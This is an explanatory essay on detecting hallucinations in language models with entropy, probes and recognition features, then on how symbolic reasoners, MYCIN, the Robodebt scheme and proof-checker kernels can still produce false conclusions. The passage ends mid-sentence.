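A model can write a fluent sentence while giving its words a low probability. When it has to guess a birthday, for example, it may spread probability across many months and days, and this uncertainty is visible in the probabilities even though it isn't in the finished sentence. Pretraining pushes these probabilities towards a weak form of calibration, which later training can undo.

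Perplexity, which is high when a model gave a low probability to the tokens it produced, separates fabricated answers from correct ones fairly well on short trivia questions. Obeso and colleagues used it to score answers from Llama-3.3-70B and got an AUROC of 0.81 on these questions, but 0.64 on long answers to medical questions.

One likely reason for the drop is that a token can be improbable for reasons unrelated to facts. For example, "Patients should take" and "The patient should take" split the probability between them although they mean the same thing, and a long answer contains many such choices. Measuring uncertainty about the fact itself requires grouping the different wordings of each answer.

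### Agreement across repeated answers

Semantic entropy does this. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, sets out the procedure. First, ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on. Next, group the answers by meaning. A second model judges whether one answer follows from another, and two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other. Then take each group's share of the answers, p, and compute

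H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the groups. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a model answers ten times where a certain judge was born. Four answers name Leeds, three name York and three name Hull. The shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.09 nats

If all ten answers name Leeds, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. If each answer names a different city, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

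Now suppose the judge was born in York. Ten answers of "Leeds" still give an entropy of 0, because the formula doesn't account for whether the answers are correct. Low entropy shows only that the model keeps producing the same answer, so *HalluScan* is too generous when it describes low entropy as a suggestion of "factual grounding".

The method dates from 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues made it well known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They aimed to catch errors that change arbitrarily from one sampled answer to the next, and did not claim to catch errors that a model makes consistently. They called the arbitrary errors "confabulations", but Kim and colleagues now use that word for errors that persist.

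*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that consistent errors, in which the model gave the same answer all ten times, made up about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. It proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, so that the uncertainty shows up as disagreement between answers.

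The share of hallucinations with low semantic entropy also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the draws are. *HACK* (2025) found such hallucinations in Mistral models at a temperature of 1, and more of them at 0.5. This is expected, because as the temperature approaches zero, the model gives the same answer every time and the entropy falls to 0, whether the answer is true or false. A user who repeats a question in a product with a low temperature will therefore get matching answers even when they are wrong.

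Generating several answers also costs money, and it may not improve detection much. On Qwen3-4B's mathematics answers, Yang and colleagues got a macro F1 of 0.76 from the lowest token probability in a single answer, compared with 0.75 from semantic entropy over five answers and 0.78 from simple agreement among the five.

Long texts raise a further problem, because each sentence becomes part of the prompt for the next. If the model has just written that the judge was born in Leeds, it is less uncertain when it adds that she went to school there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect in four Qwen3 models, using web searches to find unsupported claims. When several such claims appeared in a row, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims than on the first. There were also almost four times as many later claims as first ones.

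In the largest of these models, with 8 billion parameters, a claim had about a 29% chance of being unsupported if it followed a supported claim and about a 50% chance if it followed an unsupported one. The effect remained when Chakrabarti kept only responses that contained both kinds of claim, which suggests that errors clustering on difficult topics don't explain it alone. A reader who finds one invented detail should be more suspicious of what comes after it, even if the model repeats that detail consistently.

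### How a model recognizes a name

A model's activations may differ between facts it has learned and facts it hasn't, even when its output is consistent. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on names.

Ferrando and colleagues tested which attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs Gemma 2 could recall. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation down into a small number of components. Some components were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. For example, a known-entity component responded to "12 Angry Men" and an unknown-entity component responded to "20 Angry Men". The same two components also distinguished "Michael Jordan" from "Michael Joordan".

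A correlation like this could be incidental, so the researchers changed the activations to see how the answers changed. The technique, called steering, adds a multiple of a component's direction to the activation while the model runs. When they strengthened the unknown-entity component, Gemma 2 2B declined almost every question, including one about LeBron James's birthplace. When they strengthened the known-entity component on a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the model stopped declining and gave a birth date of August 1, 1994. As a control, they added randomly chosen components.

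They also altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-entity component reduced refusals only slightly across 100 questions about unknown entities. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar patterns with smaller effects.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model declines to answer by default. A question about something familiar activates features that inhibit this default, so the model answers, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact, the default can still be switched off, and the model makes something up. In a steering experiment described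 in IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but answered once the researchers injected signals of familiarity.

This explains why a model may decline a question about an obscure person and then invent a detail about a famous one. It also limits the signal's usefulness, because recognizing a name is different from knowing the answer. A detector based on recognition will pass a false statement about someone the model recognizes. Ferrando and colleagues also found a separate component, associated with text about undisclosed or unknown information, that was more active before wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.73.

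### Errors that use the same route as facts

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested the hypothesis that activations mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored associations with the subject, and that these associations lead to false answers as well as true ones.

Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association helps with some questions, but it can also make a model complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Cheang and colleagues contrast this with "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", which they give as a correct completion. Obama actually taught law in Chicago and took his degrees in New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so their mistake seems to support their point about how plausible such associations look. Their other example is Brenda Johnston,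 about whom the model has no information. If it completes her birthplace as "Portland", the answer has little to do with her name.

To sort errors into these two kinds, they ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with attention to the subject's name blocked. Attention is the mechanism by which a network carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed between the two runs, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical. A larger change means the answer depends more on the subject. They took the average change for correct answers as the threshold and classed wrong answers above it as associated hallucinations and all other wrong answers as unassociated hallucinations.

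The prompts asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Of 12,293 answers from LLaMA-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary because it is an average of correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it. Associated and unassociated errors are best understood as two ends of a scale.

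They then tested six signals on each kind of error separately. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
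| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

All the signals detect unassociated errors. On associated errors, token probability and popularity do no better than chance, and the best signal rates the wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than the right one only 69% of the time. The Mistral model showed the same gap between the two types of error.

One objection to this comparison is that the blocking test defines associated errors as those that depend heavily on the subject, so we would not expect attention to the subject to distinguish them from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also corrupted the activations at the subject's name and at the last token, which the sorting did not use, and correct answers and associated errors again responded alike. The sorting also does not easily explain the poor results for popularity and answer agreement.

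In a second experiment, the researchers tried to train the model to decline. They paired 1,000 questions that had produced one kind of error with refusals, kept 1,000 correct answers unchanged, and tested the model on new questions. The model declined 82% of unassociated-error questions after training on that kind, but only 33% of associated-error questions after training on those. The model trained on unassociated errors also declined associated-error questions about as often as questions it had previously answered correctly (28% and 29.5%).

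Associated errors were a minority overall but were concentrated among well-known people. Cheang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to divide the subjects into three groups. In the least popular group, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 14% and 34%, so almost a third of the errors were the kind that detectors handle badly. A lawyer who asks about a leading case may face the same problem, although the experiments covered only four facts about people, in two small open models. Neither model was trained to reason at length before answering, and Cheang and colleagues did not test stated confidence.

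### Probes for longer texts

The activation signals in the table above come from probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations from answers labelled right or wrong. Running a trained probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway.

Obeso and colleagues built probes for long answers, which mix true and false statements. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations because each occupies specific tokens that a probe can score as the model writes them. To get training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet extract the entities from long answers, search the web for each and label it as supported or not. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and converts it to a probability. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. An entity's score is the highest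 score among its tokens.

These are the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | Short trivia answers | Long factual answers | Long medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| LoRA probe | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The medical column is the most relevant to high-stakes use. It is also the most impressive, because the probes were not trained on those questions. The labels are noisy, however. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled entities. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in Wikipedia text, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly rejected 16% of the unchanged entities.

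A probe trained on one model can also score text written by another, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of what it achieves on its own model's text. Users of closed models can't read those models' activations, but they could run the finished text through an open model and probe that instead. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model doesn't have the knowledge to recognize what a larger one got right.

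Some errors combine real entities incorrectly. For example, a sentence can name a real drug and a real dose, but the dose can be wrong for that drug. Obeso and colleagues call these errors relational, and their probes don't reliably catch them. Many dangerous mistakes in medicine and law have this form, such as citing a real case for something it didn't decide.

A probe that does well on one set of questions may not do well on another. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them without further training on HaluEval and PopQA. A conventional probe on Gemma-2-2b had an AUROC of 0.77 on new TriviaQA questions but only 0.54 on PopQA, which asks about obscure entities.

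Probes trained to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones may learn shortcuts like answer length. One remedy is to append the word "True" or "False" to each answer and train the probe to predict whether that word is the right verdict. Each answer, correct or wrong, appears equally often with the right verdict and the wrong one, so length alone can't be used to predict whether the verdict is right. Across three models, probes trained this way had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, and they beat conventional probes in five of six comparisons.

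The design doesn't rule out every shortcut. If short answers are more often correct, a probe can still learn that "short answer plus True" is usually right and "short answer plus False" usually wrong. Bhandari and colleagues concede this possibility, though the better transfer is some evidence against it, because a shortcut specific to TriviaQA shouldn't help much on other datasets. They also read the activations at a different token from the conventional probes, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and even the best transferred result, 0.74, means the probe would rank the wrong answer above the right one in about a quarter of all pairs.

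### What the detectors pick up

A high AUROC can hide which errors a detector finds. Kim and colleagues also used the labels from their re-elicitation test to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, on the same two small models. Seven of the methods were detectors based on uncertainty estimates, and their average scores were 0.61 for expressed uncertainty, 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. So the detectors rated hallucination most likely in cases where the model would express uncertainty, which are not hallucinations.

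If an evaluation counts every reply that isn't correct as a hallucination, a detector gets credit for flagging "I don't know", which readers can recognize without help. This may explain some of the good results in published tests, but it can't explain those of Cheang and colleagues, whose prompts asked the model to complete a sentence.

Few confabulations remain when the model is invited to say "I don't know". The detectors missed half of those on average, compared with about a third without the invitation, though the rate varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. Semantic illusions accounted for far more of the undetected errors than confabulations did, because they made up 64% of the wrongly answered questions with the invitation and the detectors missed 36% of them.

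Methods that rely on the wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. Among the uncertainty-based detectors, those that read activations were best at finding confabulations. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that activations hardly separate associated errors from facts, because the two studies sort errors differently. A confabulation about an unfamiliar name is probably an unassociated error, which is easy to detect from activations. A false but strongly associated answer might persist under every paraphrase or only some, so it could fall into either of Kim and colleagues' categories.

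### Using a score to decide what to check

Obeso and colleagues report that their best probes find roughly 70% of invented entities in long texts, while wrongly flagging 10% of the real ones. In a draft with 100 names, dates and citations, 20 of them invented, the probe would flag about 14 of the invented items and 8 of the real ones. Someone who checked only those 22 items would find 14 errors, compared with four or five in 22 items chosen at random, but would miss the six inventions among the 78 unflagged items.

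If only two of the 100 items are invented, the same probe flags about 11 items, of which one or two are invented. Its AUROC hasn't changed, but nearly nine in ten of its warnings are now mistaken, and a busy reader may start to ignore them. This problem will become more common as models improve and invent less.

A stricter threshold also makes the model withhold correct answers. Obeso and colleagues had a model abstain on SimpleQA questions whenever the probe's score rose above a limit. A smaller share of the answers it gave were wrong, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also lost about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for high-stakes use.

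These signals can therefore help rank statements for checking, but they can't confirm that any of them is correct. The same is true of the easiest test for a user, which is to ask again in a new conversation. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong, and the point needs a source. Even when they agree, the model may be repeating the same mistake, so any answer that someone will act on still needs a source.

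## What a symbolic system guarantees and how it still goes wrong

Because a symbolic system can show the facts and rules behind each answer, people sometimes say that such systems do not hallucinate. *Symbolic Reasoning Methods in Neural Architectures and Large Language Models* (Barua, Das and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this view. It says that traditional reasoners guarantee soundness, but it overstates that guarantee by explaining soundness as "no false conclusions".

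### Soundness, completeness and decidability

A knowledge base K entails a statement s if s is true in every possible situation in which everything in K is true. An inference procedure derives s from K if it reaches s in a finite number of steps.

- A procedure is sound if K entails every s that the procedure derives from K.
- A procedure is complete if it derives every s that K entails.
- A logic is decidable if some procedure always stops with the correct answer, yes or no, to the question whether K entails s.

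None of these definitions refers to the actual world, so a sound procedure can still derive false statements if K contains one. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a program that derives nothing is sound and one that derives every statement is complete. A useful system has to limit what it derives without missing much of what follows from K.

Decidability depends on how much the logic can express. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure decides first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "if", "every" and "some". Complete procedures for it do exist, such as resolution, which adds the denial of s to K and searches for a contradiction. The search eventually succeeds if K entails s, but otherwise it may run forever, and an observer can't distinguish an endless search from a long one. Practical systems therefore use a more limited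 logic, or stop after a set time and return "unknown".

Barua and colleagues include engines for Prolog, a logic programming language, among the systems that are sound and complete within well-defined frameworks. But ordinary Prolog isn't complete, because it can fail to find an answer that follows in one step from its knowledge base. Suppose the knowledge base contains the rule "X interacts with Y if Y interacts with X", followed by the fact that fluconazole interacts with warfarin. Asked whether warfarin interacts with fluconazole, Prolog tries the rule first and swaps the names. It then tries the rule again, swaps them back, and keeps repeating this without ever reaching the fact.

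### A derivation and a missing fact

Co-amoxiclav is a medicine that combines amoxicillin with a second ingredient. A small knowledge base can establish that a patient, Ana, should not take it:

- Fact 1: Ana is allergic to penicillins.
- Fact 2: Amoxicillin belongs to the penicillins.
- Fact 3: Co-amoxiclav contains amoxicillin.
- Rule 1: If a patient is allergic to a class and a drug belongs to that class, the drug is unsafe for that patient.
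- Rule 2: If a medicine contains a drug that is unsafe for a patient, the medicine is unsafe for that patient.

Working backwards from the question "Is co-amoxiclav unsafe for Ana?", the program produces this trace:

1. Try rule 1 on co-amoxiclav. The knowledge base lists no class for it, so this attempt fails.
2. Try rule 2. By fact 3, co-amoxiclav contains amoxicillin, so the question becomes whether amoxicillin is unsafe for Ana.
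3. Try rule 1 on amoxicillin. Fact 1 supplies the allergy and fact 2 supplies the class, so amoxicillin is unsafe for Ana.
4. By rule 2, co-amoxiclav is unsafe for Ana.

Questions like this one are decidable. The knowledge base has four names (Ana, penicillins, amoxicillin and co-amoxiclav) and four relations between pairs of names (allergic to, belongs to, contains and unsafe for). These allow at most 4 × 4² = 64 statements, so a program that keeps adding new conclusions must eventually stop.

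Without fact 2, the third step fails because nothing connects amoxicillin to the penicillins. No other rule applies, so the program returns nothing. It does not guess a plausible class for amoxicillin to finish the derivation, as a language model missing the same fact often would. This is the real difference behind the claim that symbolic systems don't hallucinate.

### When "not recorded" becomes "no"

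Someone still has to decide what the doctor's screen displays when the program returns nothing. A statement the system can't derive counts as false under the closed-world assumption, but under the open-world assumption it counts as unknown unless the system can derive that it is false. Prolog's built-in "not" makes the closed-world assumption, while OWL, a standard language for medical and other terminologies, makes the open-world one.

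Suppose a programmer adds a rule that a patient may have any medicine that is not unsafe for her, and the system reads "not" under the closed-world assumption. If fact 2 is missing, the system can't derive that co-amoxiclav is unsafe for Ana, so it concludes that she may have it, and it can even print a trace of the derivation. The conclusion is false and shows no sign of doubt, so it looks just like a hallucination to Ana's doctor.

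The same error occurs with drug interactions. A database may have no entry for a pair of drugs because researchers studied the pair and found no interaction, because nobody has studied it, or because nobody has entered the result. "No interaction recorded" is true in all three cases. If the programmer shortens the message to "No interaction", the shorter message is justified only in the first case.

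The closed-world assumption is reasonable where the record is complete. If an airline's timetable lists no flight to Oslo on Sunday, there is no flight. The assumption also lets a system answer "no" without storing every negative fact, which for 2,000 drugs would mean an entry for each of 1,999,000 pairs. However, adding a fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Restoring fact 2, for example, cancels the clearance for co-amoxiclav. A clearance printed last month may no longer hold after an update, so a pharmacist needs to know which version of the database produced it.

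The open-world alternative is to check separately whether the system can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) do this with a language model in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, but the same scheme suits a drug database. If the database supports "these drugs interact" and not its denial, the screen should show an interaction. If it supports only the denial, the screen can show that there is none. If it supports neither, the screen should show "no information". If it supports both, the records conflict and someone has to sort them out. Doctors would see "no information" very often, which is presumably why designers find the shorter message tempting.

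### The argument that symbolic systems do not hallucinate

If only language models can hallucinate, the claim is true by definition. The version worth testing is that a symbolic system never presents a false statement without a sign of doubt. It follows from five premises:

1. The system derives every statement it outputs.
2. Its inference steps preserve truth.
3. The stored facts and rules are true.
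4. The vocabulary fits the case.
5. The program carries out the inference correctly.

If a programmer set the system to display "No interaction" whenever a search fails, the system does not derive that output. It would derive the message if the closed-world assumption were written into the knowledge base as a premise. The message could still be wrong, but the error would then be a false premise among the stored facts and rules, where an auditor could find it.

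Deductive steps such as those in Ana's case preserve truth, but many useful systems also take steps that don't. MYCIN, a program from Stanford University in the 1970s that recommended treatment for serious infections, gave its conclusions a number between −1 and 1 to express the strength of the evidence. Two rules that supported the same organism with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 gave a combined strength of 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. If both rules depended on the same laboratory finding, the second added little or no evidence, but the number still rose. No theorem guarantees that advice from such calculations is good, and the only way to find out is to test it against experts.

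### How MYCIN compared with specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis with those of people at different levels of medical training. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all received the same written summary of each case. The eight people could consult any books and had no time limit. The treatment the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

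Eight specialists from other institutions then rated each of the 100 prescriptions as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the raters did not know that one prescriber was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
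|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small sample. The study therefore supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, but not that it prescribed better. Its 35% of unacceptable ratings also doesn't mean that it was wrong 35% of the time. In the three cases where it didn't get a majority of acceptable ratings, it had prescribed penicillin, and many of the raters wanted a combination of drugs. In one of those cases, four of the eight raters had chosen penicillin alone themselves.

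Some of MYCIN's strengths came directly from being a symbolic system. Once someone had entered a rare disease, the program checked for it every time. In one case, a week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission was a subtle clue to tuberculous meningitis. Of the seven prescriptions in the study that missed a treatable organism, five came from other prescribers who failed to treat tuberculosis. MYCIN also covered the organisms with fewer drugs than the county hospital's doctors, who gave two or three in eight of the ten cases, though one or none would have been enough in six of those eight.

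These results took a great deal of work. The rules drew on specialists' experience, published series of cases and hundreds of records from three hospitals. Yu and colleagues credit part of MYCIN's performance to frequent updates. One of the ten cases called for a combination of two antifungal drugs that then appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals, so somebody had to read those journals and write rules based on them. If the updates had stopped, the program would have kept giving the old advice with a valid trace. The rules also covered only bloodstream infections and meningitis, and each new area needed its own rules and evaluation. Barua and colleagues call this labour the "knowledge engineering bottleneck".

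### Robodebt, a false rule applied exactly

A knowledge base can go wrong when it contains contradictory facts. A hospital record may list a penicillin allergy on one page and "no known allergies" on another. In classical logic, a contradiction makes every statement provable. "Ana is allergic to penicillin" implies "Ana is allergic to penicillin or warfarin is an antibiotic". If the record also says "Ana is not allergic to penicillin", then it follows that warfarin is an antibiotic, which is false. Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, which blocks this kind of inference. Simple rule engines don't make this inference either, but they still act on whichever record they find.

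A consistent rule that is false can do more damage, because nothing looks wrong. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid in social security benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the procedure. The program took a person's annual employment income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

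Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then stops work to study and receives benefits for the second half. Her annual income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. She truthfully reported no earnings for her 13 fortnights on benefits, so the program infers A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of them, or A$13,000 in total. The division is correct, but the result depends on the false premise that she earned the same amount every fortnight.

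Deanna Amato, whose 2019 court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had a work history like this. Such histories were normal among benefit recipients who had earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports an analysis of government data for the royal commission, which found that fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income through the year, compared with around 5% on the main unemployment benefit and between 5% and 10% on parenting payments.

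The demand for an explanation could have caught these errors, but the scheme treated the lack of one as proof of the debt. If a person had lost her payslips from five years earlier, the scheme held that she owed the money because she couldn't prove otherwise. This resembles the closed-world assumption, applied to a record that everyone should have expected to be incomplete.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. In June 2026 he approved a settlement that includes A$475 million in compensation.

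The software worked, but officials had chosen the wrong rule, so a guarantee of sound inference offered no protection. Because the system was symbolic, anyone who saw the rule could identify the mistake, which is hardly ever possible with the weights of a language model. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt, and by the end of 2016 critics had publicly criticised its accuracy. But in April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and it ran for another two and a half years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

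Inspectable rules help only if people are allowed to see them and someone has to respond to what they find. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments using automated decisions make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, explain the process in plain language, and give those affected a clear way to seek a review.

### Words that do not fit the case

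A system can also reason correctly from a record that uses the wrong word. Suppose penicillin once gave Ana an upset stomach, and the admission form has only one box for bad reactions to drugs, labelled "allergy". A nurse ticks it, so the system derives that co-amoxiclav is unsafe for Ana, and she receives a second-choice antibiotic unnecessarily. The rule about allergies is correct, and the nurse recorded what Ana told her as accurately as the form allowed.

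Adding a second box for side effects would help, but someone would have to write rules for the new category, and old records don't contain the distinction. Every vocabulary leaves something out. Allen and colleagues give the example of a formula that records 1492 as the year of America's discovery, with slots for the place and the year but none for the discoverer. Their language model could neither verify nor refute it, because the date is right within the history of European exploration but not if Indigenous peoples and the Norse are counted.

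This weakness also limits what MYCIN's results show. People prepared the case summaries from the patients' charts, so the evaluation tested what the program did with a good description of a patient, but not whether a hurried doctor would write one. A language model can also misdescribe a case when translating it into logic.

### Bugs in the reasoning program

The remaining premise is that the program does what its designers intended. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of constraints on numbers, text or other data. Engineers use solvers to check, for example, whether a control system can ever reach a dangerous state. If the solver wrongly reports that no values satisfy the constraints, the engineers get a false assurance of safety.

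*Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) looked for bugs in two leading solvers, Z3 and cvc5, by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. A language model read the solvers' documentation and wrote small programs that generate logical expressions. The researchers inserted these expressions into existing formulas, ran the results through both solvers and looked for disagreements. They reported 45 bugs, not all of which were wrong answers. The developers confirmed 43 and had fixed 40. The method can miss mistakes that both solvers share, because these produce no disagreement.

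In one case, cvc5 wrongly rejected a valid solution, but only when the formula included an extra, unused variable. Adding that variable didn't change the formula's meaning, but it changed the result, much as a paraphrase can change a language model's answer.

The standard response to solver bugs is to require evidence that a simpler program can check. If a solver reports that "x is less than 3 and y is greater than 1" has a solution, it can supply x = 2 and y = 2, which anyone can check. To show that no solution exists, it has to supply a proof certificate, a list of steps that leads from the constraints to a contradiction. *Verifying Z3 RUP Proofs with the Interactive Theorem Provers Coq/Rocq and Agda* (Bryant, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to proofs from Z3, a solver that engineers use to show that railway control systems meet the required standards. If a bug makes the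 solver wrongly report that no solution exists, the certificate should fail the check, so users only have to trust the checker, which is much smaller than the solver.

The small program that checks proofs can have bugs too. Lean, a proof assistant widely used in mathematics, checks every proof with a program called the kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes a soundness bug in a kernel as one that lets someone obtain an accepted proof of "False". Since anything follows from a contradiction, such a bug makes every statement provable.

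On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. The kernel skipped a check on one part of certain definitions. Nanoda made that check, but it failed to verify the name of a type in another kind of expression. The disproof passed both checkers because it placed an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the part of a definition that the kernel didn't check.

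The Lean developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a short proof of "False". The bug was also hard to trigger by accident, because it required sending a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would normally have rejected it. De Moura does not accept this as an excuse. The kernel exists so that users don't have to trust the rest of the program, and someone submitting a malicious proof can always bypass those other parts.

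Experts disagree about the right lesson. Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames kernels that contain too much. In systems such as HOL Light, the kernel has only a few basic principles. Developers use them to build features like recursive definitions outside the kernel, where a mistake can't create a contradiction. Paulson compares storing whole proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere. He knew of no case where an independent checker caught a soundness error that got past a kernel.

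Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported something close to such a case. An AI system specialized in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A deliberate search uncovered these mistakes, and nobody had believed a false theorem because of them, so Paulson's observation about past practice may still stand. But it is no longer a good argument against using a second checker, and developers can have both a small kernel and an independent check. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, lists three more soundness issues that AI testing had uncovered by September.

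*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. One of them, con-leche, has been proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche that would let it accept a contradiction. It still assumes that set theory is consistent and that the compiler, which turns con-leche into a running program, works correctly. To reduce the risk from compiler errors, the developers also translated con-leche into another programming language with a different compiler. Some assumption about consistency will always remain, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

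Kernel bugs are a minor worry for a hospital or a benefits agency. The bugs described here were exposed only by unusual formulas or a carefully built proof, while a false rule about income did harm in ordinary cases.

### How the two kinds of error compare

| | Hallucination in a language model | Error in a symbolic system |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Often changes with the random draw or the wording, though some errors persist | The same facts, rules and program version normally give the same error |
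| Traceability | The model's explanation may not reflect how it produced the answer | The trace lists every fact and rule used, if the operator keeps it and lets people see it |
| Coverage | The model can answer almost any question, including ones for which it lacks the facts | The system answers only within its vocabulary and stored facts, and a gap gives no answer or a false "no" |
| Ease of correction | No single stored entry to edit, and retraining can change other answers | Someone can edit one fact or rule, but must then recheck the conclusions that depend on it |

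Repeatability is useful, but it can make errors harder to notice. If a language model gives two different birthdays for the same person, the disagreement is a warning. A symbolic system with a false rule gives the same wrong answer every time, so asking again doesn't reveal the error, and it affects everyone the rule applies to. Symbolic systems aren't always repeatable, since a solver may find an answer on a fast computer but run out of time on a slow one.

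But a repeatable error is easy to expose with the right test case. Calculating benefits by hand from the payslips of one student who had worked for half the year would have shown that income averaging was wrong. Correcting the rule would also have corrected every later calculation. Correcting a language model's answer about one student does not guarantee a correct answer about the next.

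## Using logic and proof checkers on language-model output

A symbolic system needs its facts and rules in a formal language. Experts used to write them by hand, but language models can now do much of this work by translating ordinary text, a process called formalization. A language model can therefore translate a chatbot's answer so that a solver can test whether it follows from stated premises. The solver is reliable apart from occasional bugs, but the translation can be wrong even when it looks plausible.

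### How a check works

Suppose a company grants parental leave to employees with at least 12 months of service and to nobody else. Maya, who has worked there for 14 months, asks a chatbot whether she qualifies, and it answers yes. The check has four steps:

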